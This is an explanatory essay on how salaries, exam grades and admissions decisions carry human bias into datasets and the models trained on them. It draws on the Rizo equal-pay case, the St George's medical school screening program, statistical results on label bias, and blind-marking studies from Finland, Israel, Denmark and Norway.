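# Can Any Dataset Be Free of Human Bias? Salaries, Grades and Admissions as Records of Judgement

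## How a recorded number can carry human judgement

Salaries, exam grades and admissions decisions each record what a person or institution decided about someone else, although they look like measurements. Economists study these data, courts weigh them in discrimination cases, and developers use them to train statistical models, including models that screen job applicants or score essays. Whether such data can be free of the deciders' bias is a question for statistics and machine learning, and partly for philosophy, because the answer depends on what "bias" means.

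In 2009, the Fresno County Office of Education in California hired Aileen Rizo as a maths consultant for $62,133 for 196 days of work, plus $600 for her master's degree, according to Bryan Schwartz Law's *Gender Pay Gap Prior Pay Is No Excuse* (2020). The court opinion in her case, which appears in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Appendix Yovino v. Rizo*, explains how the county set her pay. It had a schedule of 12 salary levels with up to 10 steps in each, and its written procedure was to add 5% to a new employee's previous wage and find the matching step. Rizo's previous employer had paid her $50,630 for 206 days, plus $1,200 for the degree. Adding 5% gave a sum below the bottom step, as LCW's *Agency Cannot Consider Prior Pay To Set Salary* notes, so the county started her there.

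Many decisions went into that one number. A previous employer decided what her teaching was worth. People in Fresno set the job's level, the gap between steps, the 5% raise, and a payment for a master's degree that was half what her last employer had paid. The step procedure used no information about how well she would do the new job. Orrick's *Ninth Circuit Issues A Second En Banc Decision Regarding Prior Salary Considerations* (2020) reports that the county defended the procedure as objective while conceding that it paid her less than men doing the same work.

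A grade also comes from a series of human decisions. Suppose a history essay gets 62 out of 100. An examiner wrote the question, a committee decided how many marks to give for argument and how many for spelling, and a marker read the essay and picked a number. The marker may have known the pupil's name and school, but prejudice can affect the mark even if the marker saw only the writing. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, point out that students' linguistic choices signal which social groups they belong to, and that human graders sometimes hold prejudices based on those signals.

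### Record, target quality and standard

The number in the file is the record. Most people who use it want to learn about something else, the target quality, such as skill from a salary, learning from a grade, or promise from an admissions decision. When a developer trains a model to predict the record, the record becomes the model's label, and it is easy to forget that it differs from the target quality. Barocas and colleagues argue that the target is often itself a construct somebody made up for the problem at hand. Their example is "creditworthiness", which came into being because lenders needed to decide whom to lend to and is not a property people have in the way they have a height.

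The philosopher Thomas Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) says that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Kishore's 2024 review in *Philosophy in Review*). This fits the word's origin in lawn bowling, where makers weighted one side of the ball, usually with lead, so that it curved towards that side (Kelly, excerpted in *Princeton Alumni Weekly*). A referee who makes wrong calls at random, against either team, is bad at the job but not biased, because the errors aren't systematic. The claim that a record is biased has no content until someone names the standard it departs from.

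Whether Rizo's salary was right depends on the standard used to judge it. It matched the county's own schedule to the dollar, but it was lower than the pay of men in the same job, and in 2020 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that prior pay could not excuse the difference under the Equal Pay Act. Nobody can say whether it matched her skill as a maths consultant, because the procedure never measured that skill. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, credits Kelly's account with explaining that arguments about bias are so hard to settle because the two sides often disagree about which norm is genuine.

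Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a review of the book, challenges this account with the example of a basketball referee who always mistakes one kind of foul for another, equally often for both teams. The referee departs systematically from the rules, but we would naturally call the referee incompetent rather than biased. Kelly answers such cases by saying that the definition sharpens the concept for theoretical use and may differ from ordinary speech in marginal cases. Johnson defends a rival, "functional" view on which bias is whatever leads a mind or a program from incomplete evidence to a definite conclusion, for good or ill. On this view, the human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is a useful bias. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies that many of the plainest cases of bias do not involve incomplete evidence in that way. Berker's *Comments on Kelly*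 (2025) objects to Kelly's allowing a neutral sense of the word at all.

We don't need to settle most of this to discuss data about people, but the referee example is useful because it separates mistakes that affect everybody from mistakes that affect one side. In debates about salaries and grades, "bias" nearly always means the second kind, an error that differs between social groups. Any model of marking has to distinguish the two.

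### A model of the marker

Statisticians usually write a measurement as a true value plus an error. For a mark that one person gives another, the error has parts:

**record = target quality + shift tied to group + marker's habit + random error**

A recorded mark *R* can be written as *R* = *Q* + *sG* + *h* + *e*. *Q* is the quality the mark is meant to measure. *G* is 1 for members of the group in question and 0 for everyone else, and *s* is the number of points markers add for members of that group, negative if they mark it down. The habit *h* is a marker's severity or generosity towards everyone. The remainder, *e*, covers effects such as tiredness, a misread line, or a strong script just before a weak one. Label bias is a gap between *R* and *Q* that is systematically larger for one group than another. It comes from *s*, but *h* can also produce it, only if the groups get different markers,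 for instance because the strict ones work in particular schools.

Averaging marks from several markers reduces random error but not a bias that all the markers share. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread) of 6 points, and every marker gives one group 3 points too few. The average of *n* independent markers has a random error with an SD of 6/√*n*, so nine markers reduce it to 2 points, while the shared bias stays at 3. Differences in the markers' habits shrink in the same way as random error if those habits are independent.

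Adding markers makes things worse for the disadvantaged group. Suppose two candidates are of exactly equal quality and one of them is in that group. Leaving habits aside and assuming normally distributed errors, the disadvantaged candidate comes out ahead about 36% of the time with one marker each, but only about 14% of the time with nine markers each. Without the bias, the chance would be 50% in both cases. The extra markers reduce the random error that sometimes offset the bias.

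Collecting more data does not remove the bias either. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which concerns labels that language models produce, draws on a result by Battaglia and colleagues (2024). They showed that as the sample grows, the standard error (the usual measure of a result's uncertainty) shrinks but the bias from wrong labels does not. An analyst with a million biased records therefore gets a very precise estimate that is still wrong. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, found in simulations and on real data that collecting more labels can even worsen a model's bias when the collectors take those labels at face value.

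Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the modern form of the model, for people who label data to train machine-learning systems. They treat a label as the true value plus the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies and situational noise. They tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and two months later had re-judged everyone's answers blind. Errors clustered by both item and annotator, which would not happen if error were purely random. With the consensus answer as the truth, errors clustered mainly by item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) and less by annotator (0.30). With each annotator's own later verdict as the truth, they clustered mainly by annotator (1.19) and very little by item (0.05).

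Four annotators and one language task are limited evidence, and sentence pairs are very different from salaries. Still, the flip illustrates Kelly's point, since the same labels contain different errors under different standards. Chew and colleagues also accept that some tasks may have no single true value, only what each annotator sincerely believes is right, and this could well be the case for the quality of a history essay. Their equation has no term for social group, so the *sG* above is an addition. The omission matters if consensus is treated as the truth, because a shift that all the markers share is then part of the consensus and is not counted as error.

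Nobody can tell *s* from a real difference in *Q* using the marks alone. If one group averages 3 points lower, the equation fits equally well with a 3-point shift and no difference in quality, with no shift and a 3-point difference, or with any mixture. Li and colleagues hold that nobody can establish label bias from data alone, because it exists only relative to a "construct of interest", their name for the target quality. Their measure covers more than a shift, since it compares how often the label is right in each group and would also detect a group whose marks are merely noisier. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) use the example of university admissions and assume that intellectual potential is equally distributed across social groups, so that a group difference in semester grades counts as label bias. They concede that the assumption may not hold for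 every choice of target. Anyone unwilling to make that assumption needs a reference, meaning a second record or measurement to compare with the first, and then has to ask how good the reference is.

### Four ways in

Bias enters a record most obviously through the decision itself, as when a marker lowers a grade because of the student's dialect or a manager rates one group's work more harshly. Barocas and colleagues observe that if a company defines a "good employee" by performance review scores, its data will contain whatever biases the managers had.

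Bias can also enter through the choice of what to record, even if everyone records it accurately. Grade point average is used to measure academic success, and sales to measure job performance. Li and colleagues use the term "construct gap" for the mismatch between a measure and what it is meant to represent, and note that a simplified measure of student success can leave out other signs of it and so favour some groups. In terms of the equation, the markers have accurately measured something other than *Q*.

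Human judgement also enters through selection, the process that decides who appears in the data. A university has semester grades only for the students it admitted, and a bank has repayment records only for the people it lent to. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) explains that when an analyst treats such a sample as representative, the estimated probabilities are wrong, and so are attempts to correct for unfairness. Selection can even reverse the apparent direction of a bias, because a group held to a higher admission standard may look stronger than average among those admitted.

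The remaining way involves no measurement error, because the record accurately describes an unequal world. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) separates such inequality from measurement error in the equations it uses to simulate loan applicants. One term lowers the real salaries of a disadvantaged group, which the paper calls historical bias. Another lowers the recorded salary below the real one, which is measurement bias. Setting the measurement term to zero leaves the historical one unchanged. Something close to this happened in Fresno. The county recorded Rizo's old wage correctly and applied its rule to men and women alike, but it still carried forward whatever had gone into that wage. Mitchell and colleagues describe such data as free of bias in the statistical sense but not in the normative one. Whether an unbiased dataset should keep or remove the inequality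 depends on which of several competing standards one adopts.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

Data that record human decisions can inherit the biases of the people who made them, and models trained on the data can learn those biases. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) demonstrate the second step with a bias of known size. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with an admissions score from 4 to 20, and treated the scores as true. They then raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by a random amount averaging *b* points, and trained models on the altered scores without giving the models anyone's gender. As *b* rose to 2.5, the share of women among the top-ranked fifth of applicants fell to almost zero.

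Leaving gender out did not help because the application texts revealed it almost perfectly. The predictions reproduced the injected gap of 2*b* in proportion to how well the text revealed gender, which the researchers estimated at about 91%. However, a biased model does not prove that its labels are biased. With no injected bias, the models still scored an application about two-thirds of a point lower when the researchers rewrote it to read as a man's. The researchers suspect that the models lacked some relevant information that correlates with gender.

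The strong thesis is that no quantitative dataset can be free of human bias. Barocas and colleagues stop just short of it, writing that historical examples of human outcomes will "almost always" reflect prejudice, stereotype or existing inequality. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, stating that "measurement bias is inevitable" and citing earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach. But their own experiments support only the weak thesis. They changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for disadvantaged groups in the training portions of seven existing datasets, and found that this could do more damage than leaving out many members of those groups. To measure the damage, they had to treat the original labels as unbiased, much as Isley and colleagues did with their admissions scores.

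One well-documented case is enough to establish the weak thesis, but the strong thesis must hold for every dataset, including those that no person judged. A single clear counterexample would refute it. The strong thesis is also indefinite without a standard for judging bias. A payroll file may be an unbiased record of what an employer paid, so the interesting version of the claim concerns the quality that people take the number to represent. The cases that test both theses range from a London medical school in the 1980s to the language models of 2026, and in some of them researchers looked for bias and did not find it.

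## Medical school admissions copied by a program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a computer program to screen applications. The school received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. Lowry and Macpherson's *A blot on the profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that the school interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those. The school therefore rejected most applicants without meeting them. Franglen was one of the assessors who read the applications, which took a lot of time. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that he also hoped a program would treat every application in the same way, which the assessors did not.

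Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, turned what he found into rules, and kept adjusting them. By 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. That year the school put applicants through both the program and the human assessors, and by 1982 the program did all the initial selection. Franglen tuned the rules by hand, whereas a developer today would fit a model by machine, but the panel's gradings served the same purpose as labels in a modern system.

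The national application form had no question about race. The program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classed each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". A non-European name alone could take 15 points off an applicant's score, IEEE Spectrum reports, and women lost 3 points on average.

A school committee reviewed the program and noticed that it gave weight to names and birthplaces. Franglen assured the members that these rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, recounts in his blog post *A Racist Episode* that a junior administrator, William Evans, raised concerns about discrimination in 1984. Evans's line manager told him to keep them confidential "lest Dr Collier should hear of it".

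Collier found out about it in November 1986 when passing an open office door while Evans was processing forms. The screen showed questions about the applicant's gender and ethnicity. Collier asked Evans to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19, which meant an interview. When Evans changed the same form to female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37, which meant rejection (a high score evidently counted against the applicant). The 18-point difference equals the 15 points for a name plus the 3 for being a woman. Collier had improvised a very small audit experiment, which tests a system with cases that are identical except for a cue such as a name. Franglen then happened to come in and, when told that his program was illegal, replied, "It used to be worse."

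The next day Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. In 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is 3% of applicants, but the school interviewed only about 500 people a year. The commission decided against serving a formal notice on the school, which had cooperated. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had turned down.

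### What agreement with the panel measured

Franglen checked his program against the panel's marks. A program that reproduces those marks also reproduces any bias in them for or against a group, so a perfect match would have meant that the program treated women and minorities exactly as the panel did.

Some arithmetic shows how little the check could reveal. Take the figure of 60 wrongly refused applicants at face value, and assume that the number of interviews was fixed, so that 60 other people got interviews in their place. Now imagine a second program that matches the panel in everything except that it ignores sex and race. It disagrees with the panel about those 120 people and nobody else, so it agrees on 1,880 cases out of 2,000, or 94%. IEEE Spectrum describes Franglen's 90–95% as an agreement rate of just this kind. A fair program would have landed inside his range, and so could an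 unfair one. Worse, anyone tuning the fair program for closer agreement would have gained up to 6 percentage points by putting the penalties back in. (Lowry and Macpherson call the figure a correlation between gradings, and nobody can do the same sum for a correlation without the scores themselves.)

This arithmetic means that program and panel could agree 94% of the time even if they differed completely over sex and race, so the figure cannot show that the panel shared the program's bias. People tend to infer this from the figure anyway. Lowry and Macpherson, for example, mention the high correlation and conclude that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias "already in the system". Better evidence is Franglen's explanation that he had derived the rules about names and birthplaces from past admissions. He gave it in defence of the program, but it also incriminated a panel on which he sat.

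The penalties don't seem to have tracked a real difference in quality. Women and minority applicants had a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record. The editorial rejects the excuse that some overseas doctors lack the English to practise medicine, because everyone who applied to St George's on the national form would have had a good command of the language. And if the standard is that the same form should get the same answer, Collier's two scores are enough to show that the program didn't meet it.

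The program did apply the penalty more consistently than the panel. An assessor might overlook a surname in a hurry or be in a generous mood, but the program applied its penalty every time. This consistency also made the penalty easy to prove. The commission could examine the rule that took points off for a name, and Collier could switch two fields and see the score change. Nobody could have tested the assessors' private reactions this way in 1978.

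### Why the student body looked fine

St George's seemed an unlikely place to find racial discrimination, because it had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring" because of what it suggested about the other schools.

Part of the explanation is that many minority students entered by a route the program did not control. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants arrived through clearing, the British system that fills leftover places once exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. By the time of clearing, exam results showed that the minority applicants had earned the grades.

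But clearing probably does not explain the whole difference between the two schools. If the 12% applied to an intake of 150, there were 18 minority students. About 7 of them would have come through clearing, along with about 15 of the other 132. Without the clearing entrants, minority students would still have made up about 9% of the intake, well above Westminster's share. This is a rough estimate, since the figures may not cover the same students or classify them in the same way. Perhaps Westminster's selectors were more biased, or perhaps St George's attracted more minority applicants. Nobody could tell, because nobody knew what share of the applicants came from minorities.

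The commission therefore advised adding a question about racial origin to the national form. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minority applicants should require identifying them. But without that question, the school had still used race by inferring it from surnames, and no one had been able to compare acceptance rates across racial groups. The commission also said that all staff involved in selection must find out what a selection program contains, and that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage.

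National monitoring of applicants began in 1990. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) studied 6,901 people who applied to the country's 28 medical schools in 1990. After adjusting for qualifications and other factors, they found that minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to get in. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. This suggests that selectors were reacting to names, because unmeasured differences between ethnic groups should follow ethnic origin more closely than surname. The Independent later covered a report that found minority applicants at a disadvantage in 18 of 27 medical schools. Its researchers called racial discrimination a possible but unproven explanation, so the records of ethnicity showed a gap but not its cause.

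### Decisions and later marks as labels

St George's has become a stock example for the argument that a program built on data from people's biased decisions inherits their bias, which one might call the inheritance argument. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) gave the argument its standard form in law. A review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, calls St George's a classic example and adds that past discrimination taints almost every interesting dataset, which is close to the strong thesis.

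The argument fits St George's because the program's target was the panel's own grading. But a model built on a biased panel's data need not share the panel's bias. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) considered models that predict a later outcome, such as the marks students go on to earn. Only admitted students have such marks, and if the panel set women a higher bar, the women it admitted tend to be stronger in ways that the application file may not show. A model trained on those marks will then rate future female applicants more highly, and the more biased the panel was against women, the more the model will favour them. Rambachan and Roth call this effect bias reversal.

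Suppose ability is spread evenly from 50 to 90 among both men and women, so that each group averages 70. The panel measures ability perfectly, and it admits men at 60 or above but women only at 70 or above. The men it admits average 75 and the women average 80. Students later earn marks equal to their ability, and a developer trains a model whose only input is the applicant's gender.

| What the model predicts | Men | Women |
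|---|---|---|
| The panel's decision (share admitted) | 75% | 50% |
| Later marks of admitted students only | 75 | 80 |
| Later marks, with everyone rejected counted as zero | 56.25 | 40 |

A model trained on the panel's decisions copies them, as Franglen's program did, while one trained on the marks of admitted students ranks women ahead of men. The last row shows that a developer can easily undo this reversal by filling in a mark of zero for each rejected applicant, a seemingly harmless way to use the whole file. The zeros put the panel's decisions back into the label, and Rambachan and Roth prove that a model trained this way also inherits the bias.

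Their proof of the reversal is short. Let *μ* be the average mark that women with a given application file would earn. Let *U* be how far the panel, knowing more than the file contains, expects one particular woman to land above or below that average. The panel admits her if *μ* + *U* is at least *c* + *τ*, where *c* is the bar for men and *τ* is the extra demanded of women. The average mark of the admitted women is then

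**μ + the average of *U* among women whose *U* is at least *c* + *τ* − *μ***

Raising *τ* excludes more of the low values of *U*, so the average of the remaining values rises or stays the same. In the example *μ* is 70, *c* is 60 and *τ* is 10, so the panel admits women whose *U* lies between 0 and 20. Those values average 10, and adding *μ* gives the 80 in the table.

The panel's prejudice is still in the data on later marks, but its effect is reversed. Men and women are equally able in the example, yet the model overrates men by 5 points and women by 10. If the panel raised the women's bar to 80, the admitted women would average 85 and the model would overrate women by 15. Women who apply under the new model benefit from this, but a researcher who took the admitted women's average of 80 against the men's 75 as proof that women make better medical students would be wrong.

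The reversal happens only if the panel had information that the model lacks. If the file recorded ability in full, the model could predict everyone's marks correctly, and the higher bar for women would not affect its predictions. Rambachan and Roth also treat prejudice as a higher bar for one group, and say that stereotypes, or less reliable information about one group, may lead to other results. Removing gender from the model changes nothing if the rest of the file reveals it perfectly, but can have an effect in either direction if the file reveals it only partly.

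Rambachan and Roth looked for the effect in realistic data, using records of more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. In this setting, a biased officer searches more members of the disadvantaged group, on weaker grounds, and so finds contraband on them less often. The researchers selectively deleted searches to create datasets with different amounts of bias against African Americans, and hid the officers' stated reasons from the models. As the bias grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the people searched, while a model trained on the decision to search placed more of them there. Because the researchers introduced this bias themselves, the exercise shows that the mechanism works on real people's characteristics, but not how far actual police bias behaves this way.

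If Franglen had tuned his program to past students' exam results, minority applicants might have done better under it than under the panel. Developers can replace a label in this way, but the new label can't be based on the selectors' opinions, which rules out scores like the personal ratings that Harvard's admissions officers gave applicants. Clearing would have complicated matters at St George's, because many of its minority students came through it and so had not passed the panel's higher bar. But the program may have rejected some of these students, and their marks would have offered a partial check on its decisions.

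### What inconsistent selectors make possible

Franglen counted inconsistency among the faults he wanted to remove. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that inconsistency allows a model to improve on biased people, because they occasionally choose somebody they would normally pass over, and the data then record how that person did.

In Cowgill's model, a screener decides which candidates to test from two equally common types. Type 1 candidates pass with probability *p*₁ and Type 0 candidates with a lower probability, *p*₀. Prejudice makes the screener favour Type 0, but chance influences such as mood or the weather sometimes tip the choice, so the screener picks Type 1 a fraction *q* of the time, never more than half. A developer then trains an algorithm to predict who gets tested and passes, counting untested candidates as zero. The algorithm gives Type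 1 a score of *q* × *p*₁ and Type 0 a score of (1 − *q*) × *p*₀, and always selects the type with the higher score. It selects Type 1, the better type, only if *q* is greater than *p*₀/(*p*₀ + *p*₁).

With pass rates of 60% for Type 1 and 40% for Type 0, the model selects Type 1 only if the screener picks Type 1 more than 40% of the time. A screener who does so 30% of the time produces scores of 0.18 for Type 1 and 0.28 for Type 0, so the model always selects Type 0, and 40% of its choices pass, compared with 46% of the screener's. The model does worse because it eliminates the screener's occasional Type 1 picks, much as a program that never overlooks a surname would eliminate the admissions that happened because a person overlooked one. If the screener picks Type 1 45% of the time, the scores become 0.27 and 0.22, so the model always selects Type 1, and 60% of its choices pass, compared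 with 49% of the screener's.

Some bias remains even then. The ratio of the two scores is about 1.2, while the true ratio of the pass rates is 1.5, and the scores are equal only if the screener picks entirely at random. If a prejudiced screener is completely consistent, the developer's model copies the prejudice exactly and fits the past decisions perfectly.

Cowgill's model gives another reason to distrust Franglen's 90–95% agreement. In the model, a program that corrects a biased screener matches the screener's choices at most half the time. That figure doesn't apply to a real medical school, where applicants also differ in their grades and fair and unfair selectors would agree about many of them. Even so, as Cowgill warns, developers who avoid data that their models fit badly will avoid the cases in which a model could reduce bias most.

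Cowgill's label counts untested candidates as zero, and Rambachan and Roth prove that models trained on such labels inherit bias, meaning that a more biased screener leads to a model that is harsher on the disadvantaged group. This also happens in Cowgill's setup, where more prejudice means a lower *q* and a lower score for Type 1. The two results are compatible because the trained model can still choose better than the screener did, as long as *q* stays above the threshold.

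They do disagree about what selectors know. Bias reversal depends on selectors having real insight that the file doesn't record. Cowgill assumes that they have none, and that everything hidden from the developer is noise unrelated to the candidate's quality. A developer with an old admissions file would need to know which assumption is closer to the truth, and probably couldn't tell from the file alone. Cowgill cites three empirical comparisons of human and machine selection, one of them Cowgill's own, in which the machine was less biased, but concedes that clean comparisons are rare. Cowgill also allows that bias over race or gender may be too consistent for a model to correct, which is a serious reservation for a case like St George's.

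Both results also depend on how people score the later outcome. Rambachan and Roth assume that nobody's prejudice affects it. In the medical school example, examiners who took more than 5 points off every woman's marks would put the admitted women back below the men. Cowgill considers evaluators who undervalue the successes of Type 1 candidates, and finds that beyond a certain discount, no amount of inconsistency in selection helps. With the pass rates above, that discount is one-third. A developer who replaces a panel's decisions with students' later marks is therefore assuming that the examiners marked without prejudice.

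## School exams marked with and without the student's name

Researchers can test whether examiners mark without prejudice when two people have marked the same student and only one knew who the student was. Usually the student's own teacher gives one mark, and an outsider who sees no name gives the other. Researchers can use the blind marks to estimate how much two groups really differ in quality, then subtract that difference from the gap in the teachers' marks.

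Suppose teachers give native students an average of 60 and immigrant students 54, while blind markers give the same students 58 and 55.

| Marker | Natives | Immigrants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own teacher | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Blind marker | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| Teacher minus blind | +2 | −1 | 3 |

The gap is 6 points with the name and 3 without it, so the calculation attributes 3 of the 6 points to teachers knowing the student. The four averages don't show whether teachers marked immigrants down or natives up. They would be the same if teachers were 2 points more generous than outsiders to everyone but marked immigrants down by 3, or if they were 1 point stricter with everyone but marked natives up by 3.

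The earlier model of a mark, *R* = *Q* + *sG* + *h* + *e*, makes the assumptions explicit. Write 1 for the teacher and 0 for the blind marker, and subtract one mark from the other:

**R₁ − R₀ = (s₁ − s₀)G + (h₁ − h₀) + (e₁ − e₀)**

The quality *Q* cancels out if both people marked the same work. Averaging over many students removes the random error, and comparing the groups removes the difference in severity, as long as both groups had the same mix of markers. That leaves *s*₁ − *s*₀, the teachers' bias minus the blind markers' bias, which equals the teachers' bias only if the blind markers have none. Any bias they share also cancels out, so it is counted as a real difference in quality.

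### The same answers marked twice in Finland

Finland's school-leaving exams allow this comparison because they are marked twice. The student's teacher marks the answers first, to give the student an early idea of the result. A randomly assigned outside marker, called a censor, then marks them again, and only the censor's score counts. Both use a detailed rubric. The exams went digital between 2016 and 2019, and since then only the teacher has seen the names. In *The extent and consequences of teacher biases against immigrants*, Sahlström and Silliman (2024) compared the two scores on about 550,000 tests by 110,486 students. They counted students as immigrants if all their known parents were born abroad.

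Relative to the censors' marks, teachers marked immigrants 0.06 standard deviations (SD) lower than natives. If exam marks have an SD of 15 points, that gap is a little under 1 point. Adjusting for income, parents' education and unemployment raised the estimate to 0.07 SD, so family background did not explain the gap. The same calculation for boys against girls gave only 0.005 SD.

Nearly all of the gap came from strong students. Among those who got one of the three lowest passing grades, teachers treated immigrants and natives alike. The gap was 0.04 SD at the fourth-lowest grade, 0.14 at the fifth, and 0.34 at the top grade, equivalent to 5 points on the same exam. It was also larger in subjects where markers have more discretion. It was close to zero in mathematics, where students show their steps, and largest in foreign languages other than English, at more than half an SD.

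Most teachers showed no bias. Sahlström and Silliman could estimate bias individually for about 5,000 teachers who had taught both groups, and the median was almost zero. The mean was −0.02 SD because a minority marked immigrants down heavily. So *s* varies between markers, and an average of 0.06 describes very few of the marks in the file.

Teachers penalised only the best immigrant students. Sahlström and Silliman think this pattern fits better with discomfort at seeing minority students reach the top than with a general dislike of immigrants or low expectations of them. A general dislike should lower weak students' marks too. Teachers may mark immigrants down because they expect them to do worse. Immigrants do score lower on average, but they are about twice as likely as natives to reach the very highest scores, so a teacher who doubts a brilliant answer because an immigrant wrote it is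 relying on a false belief. Boys also trail girls, by more than immigrants trail natives, yet teachers barely marked boys down.

Part of the gap may have arisen because some teachers lacked the expertise to judge the answers. The gap was largest for students from Russian and eastern European families, and the foreign-language exams include Russian, in which native speakers would score at the top. A small school may have no specialist to mark that exam. Sahlström and Silliman note that such schools may give the marking to a less qualified teacher, who may then rely more on a general impression of the student. If this happened, hiding students' names would not improve those teachers' ability to judge the answers.

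When Sahlström and Silliman compared immigrants only with natives who had the same teacher, the gap fell from 0.06 SD to 0.02, and to about 0.01 when they also allowed for subject. They infer that the more biased teachers teach a disproportionate share of immigrants. Immigrants may also choose subjects in which teachers are stricter than censors with everybody. A marker's habit *h* can turn into label bias in this way. The smaller figures are better estimates of how a name affects a mark. A developer who planned to train a model on the teachers' marks would care about the full 0.06, because those marks put immigrants that much too low relative to the official ones, whatever the cause.

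### Boys' marks in Israel, Denmark and Norway

Lavy (2008), in *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes*, found that teachers' stereotypes harmed boys in Israel, whereas earlier research had mostly claimed that they harm girls. An Israeli student's final mark in a subject is the average of two exams. The student's own teacher marks a school exam, and one to three weeks later two outside examiners mark a state exam that carries only an ID number. In all nine subjects studied, boys did worse relative to girls when their teacher did the marking, by between 0.05 SD in literature and 0.18 SD in English. In English, boys led girls by 0.11 SD on the state exam but trailed them by about 0.07 SD on the school exam.

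The two exams share a format and a bank of questions, but students sit them on different days, so *Q* may not cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Andersland (2017) points out in *The Extent of Bias in Grading* that girls may do relatively better in classroom tests than in national exams, or that the two exams may test somewhat different skills. In either case, the gaps will differ even if no teacher is prejudiced.

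Lavy tested several such explanations. One was that boys might put off studying and so be better prepared for the later exam, but a second-chance English exam four months after the school exam gave almost the same result as the first. Another was that teachers might expect girls to do better because they usually do, but boys also lost out in schools where they outperformed girls. The size of the gap also varied with the teacher's age, sex and experience, which is hard to explain by the boys' behaviour.

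One of Lavy's checks is harder to interpret. He adjusted for the marks that teachers had given students in earlier years, which he expected to reflect bad behaviour or a poor attitude. This changed the gap little in six subjects but halved it in biology, from 0.12 SD to 0.06. Perhaps biology teachers were reacting to conduct that other teachers had also noticed. But if the earlier teachers also marked boys down, their marks contain the same bias, and adjusting for them removes some of the effect he wanted to measure.

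In *Gender Discrimination in Exam Grading*, Rangvid (2018) avoided the problem of two exams by having outside markers re-mark 251 essays from Denmark's 2016 school-leaving exam with the identification removed. Boys gained 0.035 SD relative to girls, with a standard error of 0.100. This result gives no evidence of bias and only weak evidence of fairness, because it is compatible with anything from a bias of 0.16 SD against girls to one of 0.23 SD against boys. Most of the biases Lavy found would fall within that range.

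Rangvid also studied the ID codes that replaced names on Danish exam papers in 2016. Each code began with the first four letters of the student's first name, so some codes unintentionally revealed the student's sex. The code "joha" could belong to Johannes or Johanne, but "caro" had to be a Caroline. Among 27,452 students, a neutral code helped boys relative to girls by 0.047 SD (standard error 0.060), which was again not distinguishable from zero. Some boys had codes that looked female, such as Marius, whose "mari" suggests Maria. Under the strictest definition of a misleading code, these boys gained 0.15 SD relative to girls whose codes looked male. Under the loosest definition, they gained 0.07 SD, which was not statistically significant.

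Rangvid interpreted this evidence as leaning towards a bias against boys in essay marking. The published version, *Gender Discrimination in Exam Grading* (2019), instead rejects a systematic gender bias. Given the size of the errors, the later interpretation is safer, but it does not show that the bias is zero.

The Danish and Israeli studies also measured different things. The original Danish markers were outsiders who saw four letters of a name and had never met the student, whereas the Israeli teachers had taught these boys. Andersland shows why this matters. Suppose a teacher has no preference between boys and girls but rewards good behaviour. The gap in marks is then

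**direct preference + (points per unit of behaviour × difference in average behaviour)**

If a teacher adds 1 point for each step on a behaviour scale, and girls average 2 steps higher than boys, girls gain an average advantage of 2 points even if the teacher is indifferent to gender. Whether this counts as bias depends on the standard. Under Norwegian rules, behaviour must not affect marks in a subject, so the 2 points are an error that favours girls, even if the teacher didn't intend it. Blind marking removes both this error and any direct preference for one gender. The Danish study could not have detected this error because its outside markers saw only a name and didn't know how the students behaved.

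Andersland tried to separate the explanations with records from Bergen, where in 2015 a second teacher re-marked the same tests blind. The estimated advantage for girls was about the same as when teachers and examiners marked different tests (0.12 against 0.10), which suggests that the difference between tests is not the main cause. But the re-marked sample had only 99 students from two schools, and the 0.12 estimate was not statistically significant and was close to zero before Andersland adjusted for school. The teachers also probably knew that their marks would be checked.

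### Different names on identical work

An audit experiment, like the one Collier improvised at St George's, doesn't need a blind marker. Sahlström and Silliman report that Van Ewijk (2011) ran one in the Netherlands, putting native and immigrant names on written assignments, and found no bias against immigrants. Teachers in such an experiment know nothing about the student except the name, as in Denmark.

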